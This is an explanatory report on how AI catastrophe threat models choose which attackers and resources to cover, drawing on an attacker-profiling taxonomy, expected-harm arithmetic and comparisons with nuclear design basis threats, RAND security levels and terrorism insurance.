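# Which attackers and resources AI catastrophe threat models should include

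## What it means to set the scope of a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources, and how bad the result would be. AI developers adopted the practice from cybersecurity and national security, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Developers use threat models to decide which dangerous abilities to test a new AI model for and what safeguards it needs before public release.

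Every threat model covers some attackers and leaves others out. For the largest harms, such as a biological attack that kills millions, people disagree about which attackers to include. The narrowest scope covers only people with ordinary resources, meaning consumer software, modest funds and materials sold openly. A wider scope adds states and well-funded groups with their own specialists and laboratories. The widest also includes governments and companies that use AI with the developer's permission.

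A threat actor is a person, group or state that might deliberately cause the harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, separates misuse from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, from honest mistakes by the system, and from harms that arise between many parties with no single one at fault. It also counts harmful use as misuse only if the user acts against the developer's wishes. This narrower definition excludes a government that deliberately harms people with a system under a contract the developer willingly signed. Whether a threat model should include such authorised users is therefore an open question only under the broader definition.

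Uplift is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than with the other tools already available to that actor. It depends on the actor's starting point as much as on the AI, so the same model may help a trained virologist and a history student by very different amounts. The Frontier Model Forum compares models with existing tools such as search engines. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy compared them with the tools available in 2021. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group of people the model and a similar group only the internet, then comparing the results.

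Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can watch for suspicious use, update its filters and close accounts. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, points out that a developer loses all of these controls when it publishes the weights, and cannot recall the copies. So it has to decide before release which attackers it is worried about.

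### Who, with what, and how bad

Setting the scope of a threat model means choosing which actors to cover, what resources to assume they have, and how large a harm must be before it counts. Company policies tend to address all three in one phrase. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the "High" threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 policy, which a model crosses if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The word "novice" specifies the actor's training, but not whether they have $500 or $5 million, or whether they have access to a laboratory. "Known threats" gives some idea of the harm but no figure for it.

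Planners who give figures for harm set very different thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced AI models, start at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, on Anterola and colleagues' reading. The British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds of damage. FEMA, the US emergency agency, refers to extraordinary levels of casualties and disruption but gives no number. In an essay on dangerous inventions, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom's death threshold is more than 20 million times California's casualty threshold. An actor who could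 plausibly cause the lower level of harm may have no way to cause the higher one, so the choice of threshold can exclude actors from a threat model before anyone has discussed them.

Limits on actors are also distinct from limits on resources. A state intelligence service can open a consumer chatbot account for about $20 a month, like any other customer, so excluding states from a threat model does not remove their officers from the chatbot's users. A lone researcher can use a university laboratory that private savings would never have paid for, so a threat model that covers only individuals still has to consider more than home equipment.

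*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a guide to assessing malicious use, says the likelihood of such use depends on the model and on the actors' skills, resources and intentions. It warns that outsiders struggle to establish any of these three. Skills and resources can at least be described in advance.

### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang's project attempts such a description. Zhang found that many AI companies' policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", which leave evaluators to guess what the attacker can do. Zhang replaces these labels with six attributes, each graded on its own scale. The attributes recur in earlier studies of weapons programmes, biological risk and cyberattacks. Together, the six grades form a profile that describes what an attacker has to work with, without identifying the attacker.

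| Attribute | What it covers | Grades, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S1–S5) | What the actor can do with an AI model | Basic: types prompts into existing products. Intermediate: runs and controls a model independently. Advanced: builds tools and automated workflows around models. Expert: alters the weights. Pioneer: achieves what the field thought impossible. |
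| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | What the actor knows about the weapon or attack without AI | Uninformed. Aware: knows concepts, can follow a protocol. Educated: has some specific expertise, can plan an approach. Skilled: carries out the work and fixes problems alone. Authoritative: has intuitive mastery. |
| Organisational capacity (C1–C5) | The people the actor works with | Siloed: one person or a cluster of up to four. Group: roughly 4 to 12 under informal leadership. Specialised: 12 to 30 with defined roles. Structured: 30 to 100 under central command. Institutional: 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members. |
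| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | Equipment, facilities and materials already at hand | General: publicly available resources. Privileged: restricted or institutional access. Dedicated: purpose-built facilities under the actor's own control. Extensive: large facilities in sustained operation. |
| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | What the actor can buy | Minimal: under $1,000. Low: $1,000 to $50,000. Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million. High: $1 million to $10 million. Substantial: over $10 million. |
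| Time horizon (T1–T5) | How long the actor prepares and persists | Impulsive: under a day. Expedient: a day to a week. Deliberate: a week to a month. Sustained: one to six months. Enduring: over six months. |

The grades allow 12,500 profiles. Zhang keeps the rows separate because real attackers are stronger in some than in others. A small cell of home-grown extremists, for example, might have little money and no special equipment but plenty of knowledge and patience. An evaluator who is unsure can give a range, such as T1 to T3 for anyone who will spend a month or less.

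Some of the scales are better supported than others. Zhang based the money bands mostly on what past attacks had cost. The time bands come from two records, one of how long American terrorists planned before acting and one of how long intruders stay inside a computer network before someone notices them (a median of 14 days in 2025). Zhang concedes that these records measure different things and treats both as rough guides.

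The table has no row for motive or permission, though both matter for scope. Goldstein and Sastry include motive, but Zhang leaves it out by design because the attributes cover only capacities. Without a row for permission, a thief with a stolen copy of a model and a ministry with a licence for it could receive the same six grades. The taxonomy can therefore make the choice of resources precise, but which actors to include remains a separate decision.

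The infrastructure row matters most for the dispute over scope, because different kinds of barriers separate its grades. Access separates General from Privileged. A General actor has consumer devices, the public internet, open-source software and rented computing power, all of which anyone can get. A Privileged actor can also reach university and company laboratories, regulated materials, private code and administrator rights on a computer system, which institutions keep from the public. Control separates Privileged from Dedicated. A Dedicated actor owns its laboratory, so nobody can revoke its access the way a university can take back a student's key card. Dedicated and Extensive differ in scale, with Extensive reaching up to high-containment laboratories, manufacturing plants and computing clusters of the size that leading AI developers use.

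Zhang regards access as the most significant of these barriers, and it is also the one that budget measures worst. Infrastructure is what an actor already has, while financial capacity is what the actor could still acquire, and an actor can have one without the other. A student with an overdrawn bank account may have free use of a well-equipped laboratory. A criminal group with millions of dollars may find no supplier willing to sell it a regulated material. Sorting attackers into "low-resource" and "well-resourced" by budget alone would misclassify both.

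### A graduate researcher and a criminal group

Zhang describes two hypothetical attackers. The first is a radicalised individual with graduate training in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, has a budget under $1,000 and has pursued the plan for several months. Zhang grades this person S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4. The attacker's main strengths are knowledge and patience.

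For such a person, a model adds little by explaining microbiology. Zhang suggests that evaluators should instead test whether it helps as a collaborator on planning, logistics and procedure, and that they should recruit people with real expertise, such as doctoral or postdoctoral researchers, since a trial with second-year undergraduates would not measure that kind of help.

The second attacker is a group of five criminals who want money quickly. They work under informal leadership with commercial hacking tools and rented infrastructure, have moderate funds, and know little about their target. Their grades are S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2. Because they lack knowledge, the useful test is whether a model speeds up research on the target and lowers the skill an attack requires. Zhang proposes several continuous sessions instead of one, to reflect a team that works together for a short time.

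Calling both the researcher and the criminals "moderately capable" would hide every difference that affects the test. Zhang's grading still requires a lot of judgement, though. Zhang gives the researcher S2, which describes someone who runs a model independently, but the researcher has minimal experience with AI beyond consumer products, which fits S1 better. Zhang gives the criminals I3, the grade for facilities under an actor's own control, although they rent their infrastructure. Two evaluators could easily produce different profiles from the same written description.

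The graduate researcher is the harder case. This attacker has the lowest level of money and manpower in the table, but a scope limited to consumer tools, modest funds and openly sold materials would still exclude them, solely because they have access to a laboratory. Widening the scope to include "states and well-funded groups" would not cover them either. To include the researcher, a threat model has to list institutional access as a separate resource.

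### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom approaches the choice of actors through their motives. He asks what kinds of technology would make the devastation of civilisation very likely in a world like today's, where police cannot stop every small group, no authority can reliably settle conflicts between states, and people's motives vary widely. Two of his answers involve deliberate attacks.

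Bostrom calls one kind of civilisational vulnerability "type 1", or "easy nukes". Suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but among millions of people able to do it, a few would, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls the people who would bring down civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". In a type 1 world, the danger comes from the number of people the technology empowers.

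In "type 2a", or "safe first strike", still only powerful actors can cause the destruction, but they now have a reason to. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could find the other's missile submarines and destroy its arsenal in a surprise attack, so whoever struck first would survive. Leaders with ordinary motives, above all the fear that the other side was about to strike, might then start a war.

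Suppose one capable actor in a million is willing to commit mass murder for its own sake. Ten million capable people would then include about ten attackers, while five capable states would almost certainly include none. In this model, states become dangerous through incentives that would move a normal government, so planners learn little about them by counting fanatics. The count matters for individuals because the ordinary incentives of money and safety mostly keep them from mass killing.

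Bostrom's types do not determine which actors belong in a threat model, partly because ease and destructiveness trade off against each other. He compares two technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year of work. One produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. That might fall short of type 1 because most cities would probably escape, although the threat from a well-resourced terrorist organisation would grow substantially. The other produces a biological agent that kills billions from one release, and Bostrom expects civilisation to fall within a few years. Since the team, skill and time are the same in both cases, his different conclusions depend entirely on how much harm one success can do.

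### Counting expected deaths

Anterola and colleagues put the same considerations into a formula. For any one kind of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. AI's contribution is this product with AI minus the same product without it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, work with a similar formula but split N into the number of actors and the attempts that each makes in a year, so that a change in who attacks stays distinct from a change in how often they try.

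AI could raise any of these terms. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that AI added risk in seven of them. The estimated increase came from a combination of more actors, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage.

An attacker's resources mainly affect P, the probability that an attack succeeds. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: idea, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evading detection. They multiply the chances of getting through each. Chatbots help most with the first stage, where the barrier is information, while later stages depend more on physical access and hands-on skill. Because the chances are multiplied, advice alone has a limited effect. Raising one stage from an even chance to certainty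 only doubles the total, and if another stage is close to impossible, the total stays close to zero. An attacker who already has the laboratory and the skill may therefore gain more from the same advice than one who has neither. Anterola and colleagues add that automated laboratories and biological design software are weakening the physical barriers, so this protection may not last.

A simplified version of the formula, with the number of actors and the harm per success held fixed, shows what is at stake in the choice of scope:

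expected added deaths per year = number of actors × rise in yearly success probability × deaths per success.

All the numbers in the following table are invented. They illustrate the arithmetic and estimate nothing.

| Invented case | Actors | Rise in each actor's yearly chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak actors, limited harm | 1,000 | 0.009 percentage points | 1,000 | 90 |
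| State programmes | 5 | 0.1 percentage points | 10 million | 50,000 |
| Weak actors, largest harm | 1,000 | 0.009 percentage points | 10 million | 900,000 |

In the first row, a rise of 0.009 percentage points is a probability of 0.00009. Across a thousand actors, that makes 0.09 extra successes a year, or about one every eleven years. At 1,000 deaths each, that averages 90 deaths a year. The five programmes succeed only about once in 200 years, but their average is more than 500 times higher because each success kills 10 million. A planner would therefore watch the weak actors to prevent the next attack, but the programmes to prevent the most deaths.

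The third row changes one input, assuming that the thousand weak actors could also kill 10 million people at a time. Their figure would then rise to 900,000, eighteen times the programmes' figure. The two groups' figures would be equal if a weak actor's success killed about 556,000 people. The ranking therefore depends much more on who can cause the largest harms than on whether there are 1,000 weak actors or 2,000.

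Such a table can be filled in more reliably for some fields than for others. Estimates about cyberattacks can eventually be checked against breach reports, victim surveys and test networks, although one recent estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage, about $500 billion a year, has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues find that none of the three inputs can be observed. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that the count of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has seen the full chain of steps succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues decline to assign values to attempts or casualties. Experts can carefully estimate the chance of success, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

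## How defence and security planners decide which attackers count

Nuclear regulators also have few past attacks to learn from, yet they have to tell every power plant's operator which attackers to prepare for. In the United States they have done so in writing since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites. They call this description a design basis threat. It defines the strongest attacker that the law requires the operator of a protected site to be able to defeat. The government is mainly responsible for defending against anyone stronger.

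### How a government chooses the attacker

*National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains how to decide which attackers count. The guide is not binding, but many governments base their own rules on the series it belongs to.

Nuclear security planning begins with a national threat assessment. Intelligence agencies, the police, the armed forces and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about people who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a site, and discard information they do not find credible. They then describe each potential attacker. The IAEA lists 20 attributes for them to consider, including the group's size, weapons and explosives, funding, planning skills, knowledge of the site and chances of using an insider. Some of these overlap with Zhang's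 six attributes for AI misuse, but Zhang's list has no equivalent for motive or willingness to die. Planners must also allow for abilities that no attacker has yet shown, because a site that prepares only for known threats may not stop later ones.

Next, the planners narrow the list by identifying the targets where an attack could have radiological consequences that their government defines as unacceptable. They can drop any attacker who lacks the ability to cause that much harm. They can also drop a capable attacker who has neither motive nor intention, but the IAEA urges caution here because there may be little evidence about what a highly capable group wants. Officials record their reasons for each exclusion and reconsider it if new information undermines those reasons.

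Planners must not exclude an attacker on the grounds that a site's existing security would stop it. The IAEA explains that an operator might later remove a security measure if no attacker in the official description made it necessary. Suppose only a fence keeps lightly armed thieves out of a store, and planners omit such thieves from the description because the fence works. The operator could then cite the description to justify removing the fence.

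The planners build one or more composite types from the attackers who remain. The IAEA tells them to combine traits that could realistically occur together, rather than take the worst trait of every group. They then adjust the result for policy. A government that wants a margin for error will assume a stronger attacker than its intelligence suggests. A government worried about expense may assume a weaker one. It first compares the cost of protection with the benefits of the site and with how the country protects other dangerous materials, such as explosives and chemicals. A design basis threat is therefore partly a decision about how much security to buy. Finally, the planners adapt the description to the location and layout of particular sites and review it regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months.

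The government also has to set the level of attacker capability above which it, rather than the operator, is mainly responsible for defence. The IAEA's reason is that an operator may lack the means to resist very capable attackers. The design basis threat has to stay below this level, and the government covers stronger threats in its own contingency plans. The operator may still have to help against these threats, for example by limiting the damage.

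Where an attack would do less harm, the regulator can keep the threat information to itself and tell operators which security measures to install, instead of giving them a full design basis threat. A full design basis threat gives an operator more freedom to design its own defences, but it requires more expertise from both the operator and the regulator.

### The attacker in American law

The American description is partly public. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the version current in July 2026, requires nuclear power plants to prepare for a violent assault by well-trained, dedicated attackers who have military skills and are willing to kill or be killed. They carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents, and may arrive by land or water, in several groups and through several entrances. An employee may help them by passing on information,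 disabling alarms or joining the fighting. Operators also have to prepare for vehicle bombs, boat bombs, cyber attacks and insider threats. A similar list covers the theft of the materials most useful for nuclear weapons.

The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced much of the regulation's current wording, explains that the public text omits the number of attackers, the size of the bombs and the exact weapons for security reasons. Those details are in restricted documents, which the NRC can update without amending the regulation as long as the changes fit its general terms. This secrecy keeps useful information from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the assumed force is realistic.

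The attacks of 11 September 2001 led the NRC to assume a stronger attacker. In April 2003 it ordered power plants to prepare for greater threats, which meant adding guards, patrols and barriers, and checking vehicles farther from the buildings. In 2005 Congress told it to revise the regulation and consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks, large explosives, attacks from the air and coordinated assaults by several teams. The 2007 rule added boats, boat bombs, cyber attacks and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with an armed assault.

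Several people who commented on the proposed rule said this was not enough and wanted plants to be ready for a force of about 19, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The NRC disagreed, pointing out that a US government report on terrorism had described that day as four separate but coordinated hijackings. By that count, each attack involved only four or five people. But the NRC also acknowledged that the FBI had treated the whole day as a single act by four coordinated teams. Planners can therefore agree on the facts of a past attack and still derive very different attackers from it, depending on what they count as one attack.

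Aircraft were also disputed, and an advocacy group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had petitioned for plants to be surrounded by shields that could withstand a jumbo jet. When the NRC proposed the new rule, it thought that others were better placed to prevent an attack from the air, because stronger airport and airline security offered the best protection. The regulation current in July 2026 still does not mention aircraft, although their use as weapons in 2001 had shown that the danger was real.

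In the 2007 notice, the NRC described its standard as the attacker features that private security forces should reasonably have to defend against. That standard depends on the limits of private guards as well as on terrorists' abilities. If the government took over guarding the plants, the same evidence about terrorists could justify a stronger design basis threat.

### Turkey Point and the enemy of the United States

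Another American regulation excludes some attackers based on who they are. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13, 1967) exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing design features or other measures specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person".

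The rule dates from a dispute that the federal appeals court in Washington described in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). In early 1966 the Florida Power & Light Company applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself in court, feared that Cuba might bomb them. He argued that the relevant risk was that of an attack during the plant's whole working life, which he expected to run from 1970 to 2011, rather than in 1967.

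The board that heard the application let Siegel take part, then asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal regulator at the time, whether the board should consider enemy attacks. The Commission told it not to, and sent a copy of a proposed rule that would make this general policy. The board therefore stopped Siegel from questioning witnesses on the subject. Siegel challenged both the permits for Turkey Point and the new rule.

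The Commission gave three reasons for its policy. Nobody could accurately predict how an enemy would attack or design a civilian plant to withstand it, because the enemy could use any modern weapon. Defence against foreign enemies was traditionally the military's job, and all citizens shared the burden. Much of the relevant information was secret, and the Commission did not want to discuss the rest in public hearings. It added that a reactor's containment and rapid shutdown systems might be useful in an attack, though that was not their purpose. Other structures vital to the economy faced the same danger, and the Commission saw no reason to treat reactors differently.

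The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Commission in August 1968. It found nothing in the Atomic Energy Act that required the Commission to consider enemy attacks. The court reasoned that Congress had wanted a civilian nuclear industry, and that applicants might never build plants if they had to prove them safe from foreign enemies for decades. Congress did expect an applicant to show that its plant was secure against the applicant's "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity".

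The judges decided that Congress had given the Commission the power to leave out the possibility of an attack from Cuba. They did not find that such an attack was unlikely or that the military could certainly prevent one, and they did not assess what Siegel's point about the plant's long life meant for the risk. *Siegel* shows that a regulator may lawfully exclude defence against foreign enemies from a company's duties, but it offers little evidence on whether the exclusion makes people safer.

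The boundary is also hard to apply. Six trained fighters with silenced weapons and an accomplice among the staff would resemble the attackers that the operator must be able to defeat if they belonged to an independent terrorist group. If a hostile government had sent them, they would look like enemies of the United States, whom the operator need not design against. The guards might not learn who sent them until after the attack, if at all. The words "or other person" make the boundary even less clear, since a terrorist group could also count as an enemy. Commenters on the 2007 rule raised the exemption's scope as an issue. A limit based on capability avoids this problem, because a plant can prepare for six fighters without knowing who employs them.

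### The dispute over who should guard the plants

The division of work between operators and the government is again under dispute. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to make its security rules less burdensome and more responsive to "credible risks". In response, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), open for public comment until 27 July 2026, proposes replacing many detailed instructions with more general performance standards. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also changes drug testing and limits on working hours, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release that the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies.

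The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticised the plan in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, objects that plant owners could dismiss their armed response forces and rely on the local police. He argues that the police have other priorities, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. The group also says that security forces would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It welcomes one part of the plan, stricter protection for certain reactor fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon.

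Lyman's point about the police applies to any threat model that makes another defender responsible for an attacker. Relieving the operator of a duty does not by itself give the police more officers to take it on. Transferring the duty improves safety only if the other defender knows about it, has the means to carry it out and can act in time.

### Grades of cyber attacker

Cyber defenders have to prepare for a wider range of attackers, from bored teenagers to intelligence agencies, and often rank them on a scale. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, divided them into six tiers by how they exploit flaws in computer systems. Attackers in the lowest two tiers use known flaws, those in the middle two find new ones, and those in the top two create them, for example by tampering with a product before the customer receives it.

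Each pair of tiers calls for a different defence. Installing software updates promptly closes known flaws, which stops many attackers at the bottom of the scale. Updates do not help against a flaw that only the attacker has found, so the defender has to notice the intrusion and contain it. If an attacker has tampered with the equipment itself, the defender may be relying on a compromised device to detect the attack. A company that is very good at installing updates could still have little protection against attackers in the higher tiers.

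In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, applied the same idea to AI by defining five operational capacity levels for attackers who try to steal model weights. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers opportunistic individual professionals. OC3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state cyber organisations, and OC5 covers the top priority operations of the most capable states. Each step up assumes more people, money and time.

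These levels grade operations, not organisations. An intelligence agency might mount an OC4 operation against one company and save its best people and tools for an OC5 operation against another. "States" is therefore too broad a category for a threat model. A developer prepared for a foreign agency's routine operations may still be unable to withstand that agency when the developer's model becomes a national priority.

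RAND pairs the five levels with security levels SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker of the same number. A developer that chooses SL3 plans to keep its weights from a criminal syndicate, but not from a leading state agency. Choosing a level is like setting a design basis threat, because the developer decides the strongest attacker its defences should stop. Unlike the nuclear regulation, RAND's scale does not require anyone to choose a particular level, and a company may aim for SL5 without being able to reach it.

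The scale also grades only operations to steal a model's weights, but a state officer could get the model's help by opening a customer account. A statement that a company's threat model "includes states" could therefore mean only that the company protects its weights from theft by states, or only that it tests what its chatbot would do for a state weapons scientist.

### Grades of harm

National emergency planners often start from the damage instead of the attacker. Britain's National Risk Register rates deliberate attacks on the same impact scale as accidents and natural disasters. An event in the top category is catastrophic whether the cause is a terrorist, a hostile state or a virus that nobody released on purpose.

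A common scale lets a government compare a flood with a bombing when it decides how many hospital beds or emergency crews it needs. Doctors can prepare for 1,000 casualties without knowing who will cause them. The same scale is much less useful to a company trying to prevent an attack, because stopping a lone extremist takes very different measures from stopping a state programme, even if each could kill 1,000 people.

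Nuclear planners first ask which sites could produce unacceptable harm, and only then which attackers could cause it. In 2026 the NRC applied this reasoning to storage sites for used reactor fuel that are separate from a working reactor. It proposed letting many of them adopt lighter security rules that would not require them to protect against the design basis threat. It argued that sabotage would do much less damage at a site that has no working reactor and keeps its fuel in strong, sealed containers. Reactor operators would still have to protect against the design basis threat, although the same terrorists could attack either kind of site.

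The criticism about Three Mile Island matters because the threshold for unacceptable harm affects which attackers planners consider. If a regulator accepts a larger release of radiation, some attackers who could previously cause an unacceptable result no longer can, and planners may drop them even though nothing about those attackers has changed.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

When nuclear security planners exclude strong attackers, it is usually because they give another defender the main responsibility for stopping them, not because they consider them harmless. The armed forces are mainly responsible for enemy governments, airport security for hijacked aircraft and, under the 2026 proposal, the local police for some armed groups. Insurers draw similar lines with their war and terrorism exclusions, though these determine who pays for damage rather than who prevents it.

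Much of the reasoning about Turkey Point also fits AI developers. A private company cannot be expected to defeat every operation by a foreign intelligence service, just as an electricity company cannot be expected to shoot down bombers. Governments also hold secret information about foreign weapons programmes that a company would need to judge how much its model could help one. Zhang describes how this mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic reported that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

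The reasoning behind the IAEA's ban on counting existing security measures also applies to AI. A developer might leave novices out of its threat model because its filters already block their requests. A later team that wanted a faster or less restrictive product could then remove the filters, since the threat model would list no attacker they were needed to stop. If the company published the model's weights, users could remove the filters themselves. To avoid this, the developer would have to judge what a novice could do with the model without any safeguards.

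The comparison is weaker when the attacker is a customer. Siegel feared that an enemy would bomb the reactor at Turkey Point. When a state weapons programme uses an AI model, the developer's product makes the attacker stronger, and the victims may be on another continent. Theft of nuclear material is a closer parallel. The D.C. Circuit said that Congress did want private companies to secure such material against loss or diversion, and to keep it from people who were not loyal to the United States. *Siegel* therefore gives some support to a developer's claim that it cannot repel a foreign army, but very little to a claim that it can ignore whether it is supplying that army.

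AI safeguards are also harder to test than a nuclear plant's defences. A nuclear regulator can stage a mock assault on a plant and see whether the guards stop it. AI developers can ask a model dangerous questions, but an attacker may find one they never tried. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. American nuclear operators must be able to defeat their design basis threat with "high assurance". If Krueger is right, AI developers cannot yet offer that assurance even against a fairly weak attacker.

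The largest difference is that AI developers often have no second defender to rely on. The Atomic Energy Commission could leave enemy bombers to an air force that already had the job of stopping them. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, the developer may be the only party able to see the request and refuse it. With open-weight models, even the developer loses that ability. Government bodies have recognised limits on the release of such models as one of the strongest available safeguards, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for imposing them. Zhang adds that governments have so far mostly required developers to be transparent about weapons and cyber risks, without prescribing particular safeguards. Governments can still share the work by investigating suspects, controlling dangerous materials and deterring other states. But a developer that excludes state programmes from its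 threat model cannot assume that a government agency is watching how those programmes use its model.

Nuclear planners also assume that the government is on the defending side. The government supplies the intelligence, writes the description of the attacker and deals with attackers too strong for the operator. This arrangement does not work if the attacker is the same government, using an AI system under a lawful contract. There is then no higher authority in the country to take over, and the developer may be the only organisation that can refuse.

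## How insurers separate terrorism, war and catastrophe

Insurers also leave some attackers out, mostly because they could not afford the claims. An insurer can pay for a house fire from the premiums of thousands of owners whose houses did not burn, but only if most losses happen independently. A war can destroy thousands of insured buildings in a month. Insurers call losses that happen together correlated, and the claims can exhaust the money set aside for them. The law firm DWF, in *Lloyd's requirements for state-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2022), notes that no insurance market could absorb the cost of a major war, so the cost falls on governments or uninsured people.

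The size of a loss does not fully explain where insurers draw their limits. Property Claim Services, an American firm that tracks insured losses, has traditionally counted an event as a catastrophe if it costs insurers at least $25 million and affects many policyholders and companies. A hailstorm can meet that definition, and insurers routinely cover hailstorms. Deliberate attacks are harder to price than storms. *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Webel, 2025), testimony to Congress by an insurance specialist at the Congressional Research Service, explains that terrorist attacks are rare, governments keep much of the information about threats secret, and attackers change their tactics. Insurers ask who caused a loss partly because this affects whether they could have estimated it in advance.

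### Terrorism and the American backstop

Before 11 September 2001, American commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money. According to Webel, that was roughly four times the combined property insurance losses from the rest of the 20 largest terrorist attacks. Insurers then cut back, and businesses struggled to find terrorism cover at nearly any price. Because lenders often require a building to be insured before they will finance it, Congress feared the shortage would cause wider economic damage.

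In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the federal government to sharing very large losses. The Treasury Secretary decides whether an attack qualifies, together with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The attack must be a violent act intended to coerce American civilians or influence the US government, and it must do its damage in the United States or to an American airliner or diplomatic mission abroad.

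The attack must cause more than $5 million in insured losses to qualify, and the government pays nothing until the year's losses from such attacks pass $200 million. Each insurer then bears its losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums on relevant policies, and the Treasury refunds 80% of the rest. If an insurer with $1 billion in such premiums owes $700 million after a $2 billion attack, it bears the first $200 million. The Treasury refunds $400 million of the remaining $500 million, so the insurer pays $300 million in total.

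The Treasury must recover its payments, plus 40%, through a surcharge on commercial insurance after an attack of moderate size, but it can choose not to after the largest attacks. Once insured losses pass $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything more, so businesses with valid policies could go partly unpaid. Congress has never raised this cap, which would be nearly $180 billion if it had kept up with inflation since 2002.

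The original law covered only attacks on behalf of a foreign person or interest, so it would not have applied to an attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which American extremists carried out. Congress removed this limit in 2007, but the Treasury still has to judge the attacker's motive, since someone who blows up an office over a private grudge may not be trying to coerce anyone else.

TRIA also excludes attacks that are part of a war declared by Congress, except under workers' compensation insurance. Congress last declared war in 1942, so this exclusion would not have applied during the wars in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq. Private policies often define war more broadly. In 1953 a New Jersey court ruled that the fighting in Korea was a war under a soldier's life insurance policy, even though Congress had not declared one.

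For the attacks that matter most in AI threat models, TRIA's largest gap is damage from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Webel considers attacks with these weapons the most likely to cause large-scale losses, yet most commercial policies exclude damage from such sources, whether deliberate or accidental. TRIA reimburses insurers only for claims they pay, and it does not cover life or health insurance. After a biological attack, the Treasury could therefore certify an act of terrorism while most of the affected businesses recovered nothing. The main exception is again workers' compensation, which most states require to cover every source of injury.

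As of September 2025, the Treasury had never certified an attack or paid a claim under TRIA. The programme still affects what insurers sell. When it lapsed for 12 days around the end of 2014, terrorism exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically. Cover became effectively unavailable nationwide, according to *Crapo joins bipartisan group of lawmakers to introduce legislation* (2026), a press release from Senator Crapo's office in favour of renewal. Webel is less certain what would happen without the programme. About a third of the terrorism cover in broader policies carries no separate charge, which suggests that some insurers see little risk in it, and competition might keep them offering it.

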